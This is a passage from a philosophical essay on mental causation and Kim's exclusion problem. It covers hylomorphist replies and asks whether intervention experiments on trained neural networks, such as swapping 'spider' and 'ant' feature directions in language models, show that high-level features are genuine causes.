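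On Charles's reading, Aristotle thought that anger is a distinctive, blood-boiling kind of desire for revenge, with no such components. Someone who calmly plans revenge over ten years also wants revenge, but not in this way, and we cannot say what the difference is without mentioning the body. We also cannot say what kind of boiling it is without mentioning the desire, since blood that heats up in a fever undergoes a different process. Charles extends this account to desire in general, so the woman's thirst would also be a single state whose bodily and psychological sides we cannot define separately.

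Identity theorists also deny that her thirst is distinct from its physical cause, but they identify it with a neural state that a physiologist could in principle describe completely without mentioning desire. Charles thinks any such description would leave out part of what the state is.

Charles's view makes it harder for different kinds of creature to share a mental state. Simpson and Koons (2025), in *The Entanglement Problem for Psychological Hylomorphism*, point out that on such a view silicon-based aliens could not satisfy the psychological descriptions that we do. A shark and a human who are both hungry for fish raise a milder version of the problem. Charles could say that the definition of hunger mentions only some general bodily condition that both animals have. But the more general this condition is, the less it explains what makes either animal move.

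### The builder's skill

Charles's main argument relies on what Reece calls the *per se cause principle*. If a builder who also plays the flute puts up a house, a flautist built the house, but only incidentally. Her skill as a builder is its cause *per se*, or as such. According to the principle, if an effect involves matter by definition, so does its per se cause. A house is by definition made of materials like bricks and wood, so the definition of the builder's skill must refer to such materials too. Charles likewise argues that desire is the per se cause of voluntary movement, which involves the body by definition, so desire must also involve the body by definition.

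Aristotle thought that desire moves an animal by heating its *pneuma*, a kind of warm air inside the body. On Charles's account, the desire specifies what the animal is seeking, and it heats the pneuma in just the way needed to get it. The physiology is obsolete, but the account is attractive because it has a desire produce movement by being a desire for a particular thing. Philosophers who separate what a desire is about from what makes it effective have trouble with deviant causal chains. Suppose the woman wants to spill her host's water out of spite, and the thought unnerves her so much that her hand shakes and knocks over the glass. Her desire caused what she wanted, but she did not spill the water intentionally. Charles can say that her desire was only an incidental cause of the spill.

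Reece describes the per se cause principle as a nuanced version of causal closure, but it is much weaker than Kim's premise. It requires the cause of a bodily movement to involve matter, but it does not require a sufficient cause that we can describe without mentioning desire. Charles hopes to avoid both of the results that Kim offers this way. On his view, desire causes the movement, so it is not an idle by-product, and it is already partly physical, so it is not a second cause in addition to a physical one.

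Reece doubts that Charles can rely on the principle in general. Many interpreters think Aristotle took theoretical thought, such as thinking through a proof, to be independent of the body, and Charles is reluctant to say that it involves matter by definition. Yet theoretical thought regularly brings a distinctive pleasure, which presumably does involve the body. If the thought is the per se cause of the pleasure, the principle is false. If it is not, Charles has to explain the connection another way, and he rejects the alternatives when his opponents use them. As Reece says, this objection need not affect Charles's more specific arguments about desire and perception. His account of thirst may therefore survive, though it could not then rest on the principle alone.

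### Neural causes that we can describe without desire

In the eighteenth century, Luigi Galvani used electricity to make the legs of dead frogs twitch, which showed that muscles can contract without any desire. The woman's muscles contract by much the same mechanism when she reaches. A physiologist can describe each step without mentioning thirst, then trace the causes of the neurons' firing back into the brain. Kim's rival physical cause therefore seems to reappear inside the single state that Charles describes.

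Charles can reply that a series of contractions is not a reach, just as a twitch in a severed leg is not a jump. A reach is by definition a movement towards something the woman wants, so no purely physical event causes it as a reach. But this reply faces the same difficulty as Jaworski's distinction between actions and muscular contractions, since the contractions occur too.

Charles's more ambitious reply is that purely physical features are abstractions from psycho-physical ones. Simpson and Koons report that he distinguishes what is compositionally basic from what is metaphysically basic, or basic in the order of explanation. The quarks and electrons that make up the woman are compositionally basic, but she is metaphysically basic because they get their physical properties and powers from her.

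Something can be an abstraction and still have effects. If the woman walks onto a frozen pond and the ice breaks, her weight broke it, although her weight is something we consider in abstraction from the rest of her. We don't think of the woman and her weight as rival causes. This supports Charles, since it suggests that a neural description might pick out one aspect of her thirst and not a rival to it. However, if she is Norwegian, her nationality did not help to break the ice, although it belongs to the same woman. The unity of a thing does not guarantee that every aspect of it contributes to everything it does. Kim can therefore grant that thirst is one state and ask whether it moves the arm partly by being a desire or only by being a pattern of neural activity. Charles would say that the question separates things that have no separate definitions. But the question requires only that we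 can understand the physiologist's description without having the concept of desire, and we seem able to do that.

His claim that the parts derive their powers from the whole is a better answer, because the physiologist's cause would then depend on the woman for its causal power. But this claim is close to Koons's theory of substances, and it would imply that microphysical closure is false whether or not thirst is a single state.

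Simpson and Koons think the claim also conflicts with quantum physics. Physicists can prepare two particles in a joint state and send them in opposite directions to two devices, each of which deflects a particle up or down. If both devices have the same setting, one particle goes up whenever the other goes down. Definite instructions carried by each particle from the start could explain this, but in 1964 John Bell showed that such local instructions could not produce all the correlations that quantum theory predicts when the devices are at different angles. Experiments by Alain Aspect and others in the 1980s found the predicted correlations. Such particles are *entangled*, and some of what they can do depends on the system they make up together. If a particle in the woman's hand is entangled with one outside her body, its powers do not derive entirely from her.

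Simpson would respond by treating the cosmos as a psycho-physical whole, and Koons by letting separate substances share a "group form". Charles might be able to answer Kim with a less drastic claim, that the powers of a woman's parts derive partly from the woman herself. But entanglement alone gives no reason to believe this, because the larger system on which a particle depends need not be an animal.

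### Whether the problem began with Descartes

Thomists, who follow Thomas Aquinas, often say that mind-body problems did not arise for medieval philosophers. *Thomist Anthropology and the Problem of Causal Interface* (Otte 2025) collects examples. Robert Pasnau, who is sympathetic to Aquinas though perhaps not a Thomist, calls the mind-body problem a "historical artifact", and D. Q. McInerny calls it fictitious. They say this because Aquinas treats a human being as one substance whose soul is the form of the body, so there are no two substances to bring into contact. *Hylomorphism and Mental Causation* (Jaworski 2005) also argues that there were no mind-body problems of the modern sort before Descartes, and that pre-modern ideas could solve at least one of those problems.

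Otte thinks the Thomists exaggerate. Aquinas holds that the soul is not only the form of the body but also an agent that moves it, through what he calls corporeal spirits, and Otte says Aquinas himself saw a difficulty about how something immaterial could do this. Eleonore Stump contrasts Aquinas with Descartes by saying that the soul does not act as an efficient cause (one that brings about a change) on the matter it informs. But Otte points out that she means prime matter, and that she also says the will causes the body to move. Gyula Klima, another defender of Aquinas, concedes there is a question about how an immaterial intellect interacts with a living brain.

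Otte asks how an immaterial thing could affect a material one, which is a different problem from exclusion. The exclusion problem could arise even if everyone understood perfectly how a mind moves a body, because it comes from the claim that physical causes are already sufficient. Medieval philosophers had little reason to accept that claim, since Papineau's evidence for closure dates mostly from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The Thomists may therefore be right that exclusion had no medieval counterpart. But this would show only that Aquinas had no need to address one of Kim's premises, not that the premise is false.

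Descartes may not be solely to blame for the division between mental and physical causes, since Charles himself thinks that hylomorphists after Aristotle prepared the way for him by loosening the unity of matter and form. Reece adds that Charles presumably disagrees with Aquinas, Averroes and several other much earlier interpreters.

### The animal as the cause

Charles takes the builder's skill to be the cause of the house. Reece, who has argued against this reading, notes that one could instead take the builder, as someone who has the skill, to be the cause. Janice Chik Breidenbach makes a similar choice about action. In a chapter of Simpson, Koons and Teh's *Neo-Aristotelian Perspectives on Contemporary Science* (2018), she defends *substance causation*, the view that things such as animals are causes and that their causation cannot be reduced to causation by events.

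Breidenbach criticizes Davidson's view that a movement is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. On this view, when a woman reaches for a glass, a mental event causes a bodily one, and she is merely the person to whom both events belong. Breidenbach thinks that dividing the action into these two events raises the exclusion problem, because the neural events underlying the mental event can then be said to cause the movement instead.

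She draws heavily on Helen Steward's *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). Steward observes that people constantly scratch, fidget and cross their legs without first deciding or forming an intention to, which is awkward for anyone who thinks a mental event has to come before the movement. Steward prefers to say that an animal *settles* how its body will move.

Some defenders of substance causation, such as E. J. Lowe, deny that events cause anything. Breidenbach agrees with Steward that this is extreme. If a driver notices a sign for a scenic detour and takes the detour on impulse, noticing the sign surely helps to explain why she turned. Breidenbach therefore allows that events, facts and parts of the body are causes in a limited sense, but she regards the animal as the primary cause. She argues that when we say catching sight of a mouse caused a cat's pursuit, we already assume that the cat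 pursued the mouse.

Steward uses a whirlpool to show that a whole can have effects of its own. Water molecules constantly enter and leave it. Each molecule may have a sufficient cause for being where it is, but Steward thinks a list of these causes would not explain why so many molecules are circling together. That explanation has to mention the opposing currents. She adds that a sufficient condition may be enough for something to happen without making it inevitable, so we need not assume that each arrangement of the molecules necessitates the next. An animal as a whole could similarly explain why events in its nerves and muscles are coordinated.

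The currents give a better explanation than a list of molecules would. But the currents consist of molecules too, and if the positions and motions of all the molecules a minute ago fixed where each would be now, they also fixed that the molecules would be circling together. Steward can resist this only by denying that earlier arrangements necessitate later ones. Even that may not be enough, because the earlier arrangements could still fix the chances of the later ones. Breidenbach herself acknowledges that the puzzle may show only that such coordination needs *some* explanation, which might not be a substance.

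She also considers Kim's charge that it is circular for a whole to depend on its parts while they depend on it. She answers that these dependences are different kinds of causation. The molecules sustain the whirlpool by being material that can make it up, and the whirlpool arranges them in space. This seems to remove the circularity, but if other molecules can account for the arrangement, the whirlpool has no role in producing it.

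### Acting through events in the body

In *Quantum Action and Substance Causation*, Breidenbach and Sadasivan (2025) reply to critics who want to replace agents with events. Davidson complained that saying an agent caused her own action explains nothing. John Bishop thinks that an agent's causing something consists entirely of events causing other events, because naturalism allows no other kind of causation. Breidenbach and Sadasivan answer that Bishop simply assumes that nature contains only causation by events. That is a fair reply to Bishop, but Davidson's complaint is harder to answer.

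Suppose the woman had been sitting beside the glass for half an hour before she reached for it. Her presence doesn't explain why she reached when she did. Something must have changed, and presumably she became thirsty. Breidenbach can accept this, because she allows events an explanatory role. But then Kim can ask whether the woman's becoming thirsty made any difference, given the changes in her brain. Even an epiphenomenalist could agree that the woman moved her arm, so long as she did it by means of her neurons and her thirst was a by-product. Substance causation identifies who moved the arm, but the exclusion argument is about whether her thirst contributed to the movement.

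Breidenbach and Sadasivan also argue, following Aquinas, that the powers of a thing's parts are *instruments* of the whole. An archer and an arrow can both cause the same wound, because the archer uses the arrow. Kim himself allowed that one event can have two explanations if we know how they are related. If the woman's neurons are her instruments, then the neural explanation describes how she reached.

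However, an archer uses an arrow by doing something to it. If the woman does something to her neurons, we can ask what happens in her when she does it and whether that has a sufficient physical cause. If she does nothing to them, they cannot be her instruments in the ordinary sense. Breidenbach and Sadasivan mean instead that the form of a substance determines what its parts can do. They use water as an example. No single water molecule is wet, and they think the form of water makes many molecules wet together. A physicalist would say that the molecules attract one another and so behave differently in groups.

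They also argue that if everything depended on microscopic parts, those parts would exert the same forces in isolation as they do in a substance. But physicalists need not accept this, since the force on a particle depends on what is near it. Much of the paper concerns quantum measurement, where the substance responsible may be inanimate, like Koons's ice cube. The paper therefore leaves open what a desire contributes to an action.

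### Form, matter and the production of movement

In *Aristotelian Causal Pluralism and Mental Causation*, Cole (2019) approaches the problem by distinguishing kinds of cause. He thinks Jaworski, who separates reasons from neural triggers, does not make clear how a reason relates to its trigger or why the two do not compete. His example is Morgan, a student who learns about the exclusion problem in class and cries from philosophical angst. She wants to say that the angst made her cry, but her brain state seems to have been sufficient.

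Aristotle recognised four kinds of cause, which philosophers often illustrate with a bronze statue. The bronze is the material cause, its shape the formal cause, the sculptor the efficient cause, and the statue's purpose the final cause. The bronze does not make the sculptor redundant. Cole uses Aristotle's account of form and matter to explain how a mental state is related to its neural base, and the four causes to explain how both can contribute to what a person does. On this account, Morgan's angst would be related to the activity in her brain roughly as the statue's shape is related to the bronze.

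This tells us more than Jaworski does about how the mental cause and the neural one fit together. But Kim is asking about efficient causes. If Morgan's angst is only the form of a neural state, Kim can agree that the angst makes the state what it is and still say that the neural activity started the tears. If the efficient cause is the neural activity together with its form, then Cole, like Charles, has to say whether the form contributes anything to the movement.

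Besides drawing this distinction, Cole rejects causal closure. He draws on Steward and Nancy Cartwright to argue that we have no good reason to accept it, and he thinks we have better grounds for believing that mental properties are irreducible. If he is right, that is enough to block Kim's argument. But he recognises that rejecting closure does not explain what mental causes do, and he needs Aristotle to explain that.

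He suggests that closure seems compelling partly because philosophers still think of causing as *producing*, which he considers outdated. This picture also makes exclusion attractive, because if the neural activity has already produced Morgan's tears, it is hard to see what remains for her angst to produce. On the broader notion of a cause that Jaworski also needs, two causes need not compete if they answer different "why" questions. The distinction among four causes therefore replaces the notion of causation that made Kim's exclusion premise plausible, rather than solving the exclusion problem as he stated it.

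That may be reasonable, but Koons's difficulty about chances arises whatever we mean by "cause". If the physical facts just before the woman reached fixed the chance that her arm would move, the critic will say that her thirst could not have changed it. Charles can reply that those facts could not have obtained without her thirst, and Breidenbach can reply that it was still the woman who moved. Both replies may be true, but neither explains what her wanting water contributed.

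## What interventions on trained networks show about their high-level states

Researchers can read and overwrite every number in an artificial neural network while it runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, remark that cognitive scientists could only imagine having such access to a brain. With it, researchers can come close to an experiment that nobody can run on the thirsty woman, which is to remove her thirst, leave the rest of her alone and see whether she still reaches for the glass. Networks are therefore good for testing whether high-level states make a difference to what happens, and Kim's argument applies to them with little change.

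### Two units and their sum

A neural network consists of *units*, each of which has a number called its *activation*. To compute a unit's activation, the program typically multiplies the activation of each unit in the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. A language model takes a piece of text as input and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

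A high-level state of a network is a pattern across many units. The kind researchers study most is a learned *feature*. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the value of a linear feature is the projection of a layer's activations onto a line, which is a weighted sum of those activations. A feature might have a high value whenever the text is about spiders, although no single unit does.

The exclusion argument for a network starts from the fact that the weights, the input and any random seed (a number that determines the program's random choices) together fix the output. A feature is not identical with any particular set of activations, because many different sets would give it the same value. But if the activations are already sufficient for the output, the feature seems to make no causal contribution of its own. The sufficiency premise is also more secure for networks than for brains.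 Papineau has to argue for causal closure from the history of physics and physiology, whereas anyone with the weights can rerun the program and get the same output, provided the hardware does the arithmetic the same way.

Suppose a tiny network has two hidden units, each with an activation of 1, 2 or 3, and outputs "yes" when the sum of the activations exceeds 3.

| First unit | Second unit | Sum | Output |
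|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

Changing the two units from (3,1) to (1,3) leaves the output at "yes", while changing only the first unit, to give (1,1), makes it "no". The output therefore corresponds more closely to the sum of the units than to either unit alone, although the sum can't change unless a unit does.

*Causal Exclusion and Causal Autonomism* (Cai 2018) describes a similar case in the brain. The neuroscientist Richard Andersen and his colleagues found that monkeys' intentions to reach certain goals correlated strongly with what the monkeys then did. If each intention is an aggregate pattern of firing, many configurations of individual neurons can produce it, just as three pairs of activations produce a sum of 4.

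The exclusion argument against features also seems to apply to units. A unit is a high-level thing too, since its activation is a number that different machines can store physically in different ways. If the activations exclude the feature, the physical states of the chip should exclude the activations. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, argues that the problem generalises in this way to everything that does not appear in the most complete causal model. Someone who thinks the units are real causes and the features are not has to explain why exclusion stops at the units.

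### What has to be held fixed

Interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, is the theory that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. An *intervention* is a change from outside that suspends X's usual causes and affects Y only through X, if at all. Pushing a barometer's needle does not bring on a storm, so the needle's position does not cause storms, even though the two are correlated. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold the other variables in the set fixed.

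In the two-unit network, the first unit passes this test. If we hold the second unit at 1 and change the first from 3 to 1, the output changes from "yes" to "no". Lowering the sum from 4 to 2 has the same result, but the sum can't pass if the set of variables includes both units, because we can't change it while holding them fixed. Michael Baumgartner and others have argued that interventionism therefore supports Kim, since thirst could never pass the test if we had to change it while holding its base in the brain fixed.

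Woodward replies that we should not have to hold fixed what X necessarily depends on. We hold other things fixed to check that they, rather than X, are not causing the effect, as air pressure rather than the needle causes the storm. The two units make up the sum, so they are not an alternative cause of this kind. Weslake turns this idea into a condition on causal models. Variables belong in the same model only if independent interventions could set them to every combination of their values. Nobody could set the units to 3 and 1 and the sum to 2, so the units and the sum belong in separate models. On the version of interventionism that Weslake examines, a variable is a cause if at least one legitimate model represents it as one. Both the units and the sum can therefore cause the "yes". Cai reports that Woodward accordingly rejects the premise that mental and physical causes do not overdetermine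 their effects.

Kim could object that this condition settles the dispute by ruling out the question of whether the sum adds anything to the units. In one sense it plainly adds nothing, since someone who knows both activations learns nothing more about the output from being told the sum. Weslake accepts that, likewise, if we had complete physical information about a person, mental information would tell us nothing more about what she will do. He concludes that interventionism, properly formulated, implies that the exclusion premise is false, but he thinks the way it does so reveals a weakness in interventionism.

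Not every high-level state passes the test. Suppose we alter the network so that it outputs "yes" when the *first* unit exceeds 1. Setting the sum to 4 then gives "yes" using (3,1) or (2,2), but "no" using (1,3). There is no longer a definite answer to what would happen if the sum were 4, so it is hard to see how the sum could be a cause. Whether a pattern makes a difference depends on how the rest of the network responds to it, which researchers can find out by experiment.

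### Replacing a spider with an ant

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in activation space. Shifting the activations slightly in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce the word at that point or later. They call this technique the Jacobian lens.

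The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed that the "spider" direction was active in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of activation along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model answered "6".

They repeated the experiment with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fits the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly. This suggests that later layers work out the number of legs from the animal, and that the exchange didn't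 simply insert a new answer through an overlap between the "spider" direction and the direction for "8".

A single exchange can also change several answers appropriately. Replacing "France" with "China" did so for questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly active. These directions are therefore imperfect guides to what the model uses, particularly for numbers.

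A feature can also be present without affecting a particular output. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced its "Spanish" direction with "French". When the model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it was asked to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was active about as often in both tasks, so finding it would not have shown which outputs depended on it.

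In another experiment, they took 90 questions and averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the same hidden concept, to get a pattern for the concept without using the lens. They then divided this pattern into a part that lens directions could account for and a much larger remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the figure fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect went through those directions. Woodward's definition requires this sort of control, which is possible here because the two parts can vary separately. But no experimenter could swap "spider" for "ant" while holding *all* the activations fixed. The results therefore show which patterns of activation matter, but not whether a pattern contributes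 anything beyond the activations in it.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* extends this kind of test from single features to whole algorithms. One example from Geiger and colleagues is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation, either sameness or difference. An obvious algorithm is to check whether the objects in each pair match, then compare the two results.

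Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that implements this algorithm. Two of its hidden units receive the numbers x₁ and x₂, which stand for the first pair of objects. One unit's activation is x₁ − x₂ and the other's is x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by 0. Both activations are therefore 0 if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The state "the first pair match" corresponds to the activations being equal, which is a relation between the two units.

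To state the test formally, let L be the network and H the algorithm. We need a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. In the two-unit network, the translation τ adds the activations. Changing the units from (3,1) to (1,1) and running the network gives "no", and so does changing the sum from 4 to 2 and applying the rule "yes if the sum exceeds 3".

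Researchers usually take a state from one run of the network and insert it into another. Suppose the network receives two shapes that differ and two faces that match, so the correct output is "no". If we insert the state of the first pair of units from a run in which the shapes matched, the algorithm predicts that the output will change to "yes". The percentage of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

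Trained networks seldom match an algorithm as neatly as this hand-built one does. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for the same task found no match between steps of the algorithm and groups of units. The match appeared only after the researchers rotated the space of activations and looked at directions instead of individual units. This raises the question of how complicated the translation from activations to algorithm can be before the translation, rather than the network, is doing the computing.

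### Tests that are too easy to pass

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer preserves enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
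- The network's layers have room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers in the task.

If a layer preserves all the information about the input, a complicated enough translation can extract whatever the algorithm needs and then supply activations that produce the required output. This can work even if nothing in the network resembles the algorithm's intermediate steps.

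Their experiments show that this can happen even when the last assumption is false. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and it has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm works out the answer from the order in which the names appear. Using a flexible non-linear translation, Sutter and colleagues got 100% accuracy on held-out examples from models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only when the model had finished training. The dilemma in their title is that if we allow only linear translations, we may miss states that a network encodes in some other way, but if we allow any translation, we can find whatever algorithm we like.

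Anyone who infers real high-level causes from causal abstraction has to address this result. If passing the test were enough to show that a high-level state is real, a network with random weights would have a real state that encodes the order of names, and indefinitely many other such states.

Geiger and colleagues partly accept the result. They allow that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived translation, because we can still use the translation to control the network, but they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. If a child compares shapes and faces by checking whether each pair is the same, we would expect her to succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down. A translation that works only for the original examples gives us no reason to expect this. They add that Sutter and colleagues found the required translations strikingly hard to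 learn. That seems to be true of only one algorithm, for which accuracy stayed near 50%. The flexible translations did very well with others. The appeal to new kinds of case is the stronger reply, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee that a translation will work for unseen inputs.

Limiting the translation to simple linear maps does not entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If the model has an internal state for carrying, inserting the "no carry" state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. They used a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment to find a direction that reliably had this effect.

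But the direction combines two others that seem mostly unrelated. One distinguishes sums that involve carrying from sums that do not, and moving along the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. When Sutter and colleagues removed both from the model's activations, its accuracy at addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and about the same after they removed random directions. In a smaller model, the same method made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

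Changing the "carry" direction changes the answer, so an interventionist should accept that it is a cause of some kind. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the model normally uses it to add. The evidence against that conclusion is not decisive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but it shows why researchers should remove a feature as well as change it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position in the text, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over enough layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while simple classification was hardly affected. They had also calculated the lens directions from general text rather than fitting them to the questions, which makes an accidental combination less likely. It is therefore reasonable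 to think that the model normally uses something like the "spider" direction to answer the question about legs, although removing so many directions at once does not test that one in particular.

### Whether features have powers of their own

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that a high-level description can sometimes capture more causation than a low-level one, and has proposed a way to measure this. We set a system to each of its low-level states equally often and calculate how much information, in bits, the setting gives us about the effect. This is the *effective information* of the low level. We then do the same with the high-level states. If the high level has more effective information, Hoel calls the result *causal emergence*.

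The two-unit network shows causal emergence by this measure. There are nine possible pairs of activations, of which six lead to "yes" and three to "no". Because the pair determines the output, the effective information of the units is just the uncertainty in the output:

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

Now suppose we recognise only two high-level states, "the sum exceeds 3" and "the sum does not exceed 3". If we set each half the time, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and the effective information is 1 bit.

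However, the score improves only because we produced "yes" two-thirds of the time at the low level and half the time at the high level. If we set each of the six "yes" pairs one-twelfth of the time and each of the three "no" pairs one-sixth of the time, we get 1 bit from the units too. When the output frequencies match, the high level can never do better, because anyone who knows the pair also knows whether its sum exceeds 3. Hoel can reply that treating all the states at a level equally is the neutral way to measure it. Even so, a higher score seems to show that we have grouped the low-level states efficiently for controlling the output, not that the group has a power its members lack.

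If the sum had an irreducible power, one that the two activations and the weights did not supply, the output should sometimes differ from what the arithmetic gives. An engineer who found such a difference would look for a fault in the program or the chip. None of the experiments on language models was designed to find such differences, and each relied on there being none. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", they wrote new activations into the network, and the usual multiplications and additions then produced the "6".

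The experiments are good evidence that some patterns in a network affect its output while others are idle or misleading, a distinction we would miss if we just called every pattern a useful description. But Kim could accept this and say that a feature is a cause because it reduces to the activations on each occasion. A nonreductive physicalist could say that it is a cause even though it does not reduce to them, and both would predict the same result from every exchange of activations. A hylomorphist who wants to treat the feature as a form therefore needs a further reason to think that it is more than an arrangement of activations, or an argument that an arrangement is enough for a form.

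## Which hylomorphic answers would extend to a trained network

A feature such as "spider" doesn't fit the role of a form well, because a form is supposed to last as long as the thing that has it, and the feature may be active for only a few words of text. It is more like the woman's thirst, a passing state she can be in because of the kind of thing she is. If anything in a network resembles a form, it is the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next and determine what each pattern of activations leads to. A hylomorphist who wants features to be causes therefore has to show that the network, or the machine running it, has a form, and that its features have effects because of that form.

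None of the hylomorphic works covered so far considers trained networks, though they do discuss statues, tables, molecules and, in one case, computers. We have to infer how each theory would apply to a network from those remarks and the theory's premises.

### Statues, scissors and tables

Aristotle illustrates form with the shape of a statue, and Koons complains that many modern hylomorphists take the illustration literally. On Koons's reading, Aristotle thought a statue was an *accidental unity*, not a substance. An accidental unity arises when things acquire new relations to one another without changing in themselves. Sitting Socrates is another example, since no new substance comes into existence when Socrates sits down.

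Koons is strict for a reason that bears directly on exclusion. Like Skrzypek, he thinks that if every arrangement of particles had a form, then whenever a baseball broke a window, far too many overlapping objects would have broken it. He therefore needs substances to be rare.

Eleonore Stump also holds that an artifact is nothing more than the sum of its parts, but her definition of a substance seems to include artifacts. Rooney (2023) reports that she counts a whole as a substance if and only if its properties and powers are not simply the sum of those its constituents have individually outside the whole. Marmodoro and Page object that this is too permissive, because the structure of many objects gives them properties or functions that no part has individually. A pair of scissors can cut paper in a way that neither blade can. The network with two hidden units also meets Stump's definition,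 since two units at 2 produce a "yes" that neither would produce if the other fell to 1.

Simpson and colleagues list five marks of a neo-Aristotelian philosophy, including belief in causal powers and in a plurality of substances. They give living organisms as examples of natural unities without making life a requirement. They say that real natures are few, with artifacts as a possible exception.

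Jaworski (2019), in *Hylomorphism and Part-Whole Realism*, reports a different test, which he finds in Aristotle. A natural thing has a source of change within itself. A human being develops her own organs, but a table gets its shape from a carpenter. By this test a trained network is like the table, though less clearly, because engineers do not set its weights directly. They choose a measure of error, and a program separate from the network adjusts the weights to reduce it.

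### The computer and the network it runs

Of the hylomorphists covered here, only Yates counts computers as substances, in *Hylomorphism, or Something Near Enough*. His account of how structure conditions the powers of parts does not depend on anything being alive.

The theory applies easily to hardware. In a transistor, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows through an adjacent channel. If the gate were a millimetre away, the same materials would no longer have the power to switch the current. But the form this identifies belongs to the computer, whatever program it is running. Engineers can run the same weights on chips with quite different layouts, and a learned feature is a direction in a space whose axes are activations, so no distance or angle inside the machine has to correspond to it.

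The mathematics does contain an angle, however. Suppose a unit receives two activations, a₁ and a₂, and multiplies them by the weights w₁ and w₂. If we draw the activations as one arrow, **a**, and the weights as another, **w**, the unit's total input is:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ = |**w**| |**a**| cos θ

where the bars stand for the lengths of the arrows and θ is the angle between them. Let both weights be 1. The activations (3,4) and (5,0) give arrows of the same length, 5. But the first arrow lies about 8 degrees from the weights and gives a total of 7, while the second lies 45 degrees from them and gives a total of 5. So the result depends on an angle as well as on lengths, as it did for the two electric charges.

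Even so, the weighted sum does not seem to have the role that vector composition has for Yates. The program multiplies and adds without calculating an angle, which makes it harder to answer the worry that his angles only redescribe distances. Also, nothing has to combine two overlapping electric fields, whereas circuits in an ordinary chip carry out the addition step by step, and each step has its own physical cause. The sum is the result of a process, but Yates was looking for something that determines how causes combine.

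Some experimental chips come closer to what Yates describes. Each input is a voltage, each weight is the conductance of a small component, and the resulting currents flow into a shared wire, where they add up because charge is conserved. Yates says he does not think vector composition is the only principle by which causes combine, so he could presumably accept the addition of currents as another. But it would be strange if a feature were a cause on such a chip and not on a digital chip running the same weights.

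Yates might do better to widen his notion of structure. At the end of the chapter, he suggests that a person can do the work of a waiter or a butcher only because of her place in a society, and that social structure may turn some of her conditional powers into powers simpliciter. He concedes that this kind of structure cannot be wholly spatiotemporal. One could say something similar about a network. A unit at 2 has the power to bring about a "yes" on condition that the other unit is at 2 or more, and the weights make this the relevant condition.

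In the example, though, the other unit's activation turns the unit's conditional power into a power simpliciter, and the sum is only a way of describing the two together. Yates would also be replacing geometry with an organisation defined by what its parts do to one another, and he thinks explanations can dispense with such properties more easily than with geometry. By his own standard, then, a feature would have less of a causal role under the wider notion of structure than the shape of a water molecule has under the geometric one.

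### Weights as constraints

Pinheiro da Silva, who denies that microphysical forces settle every outcome, thinks that the organisation of a whole acts as a constraint, limiting which of the open outcomes comes about. The walls of a pipe illustrate the general idea, since they limit where water can go without adding a new kind of force. As the example suggests, the whole need not be alive.

Weights look very much like constraints. They stay fixed while the network runs, and they allow very few of the chip's physically possible voltage patterns to follow a given prompt. However, the memory cells that store the weights affect the rest of the chip by ordinary electrical means. Once we include those cells in the physical description, it is unclear what is left for the network's organisation to determine.

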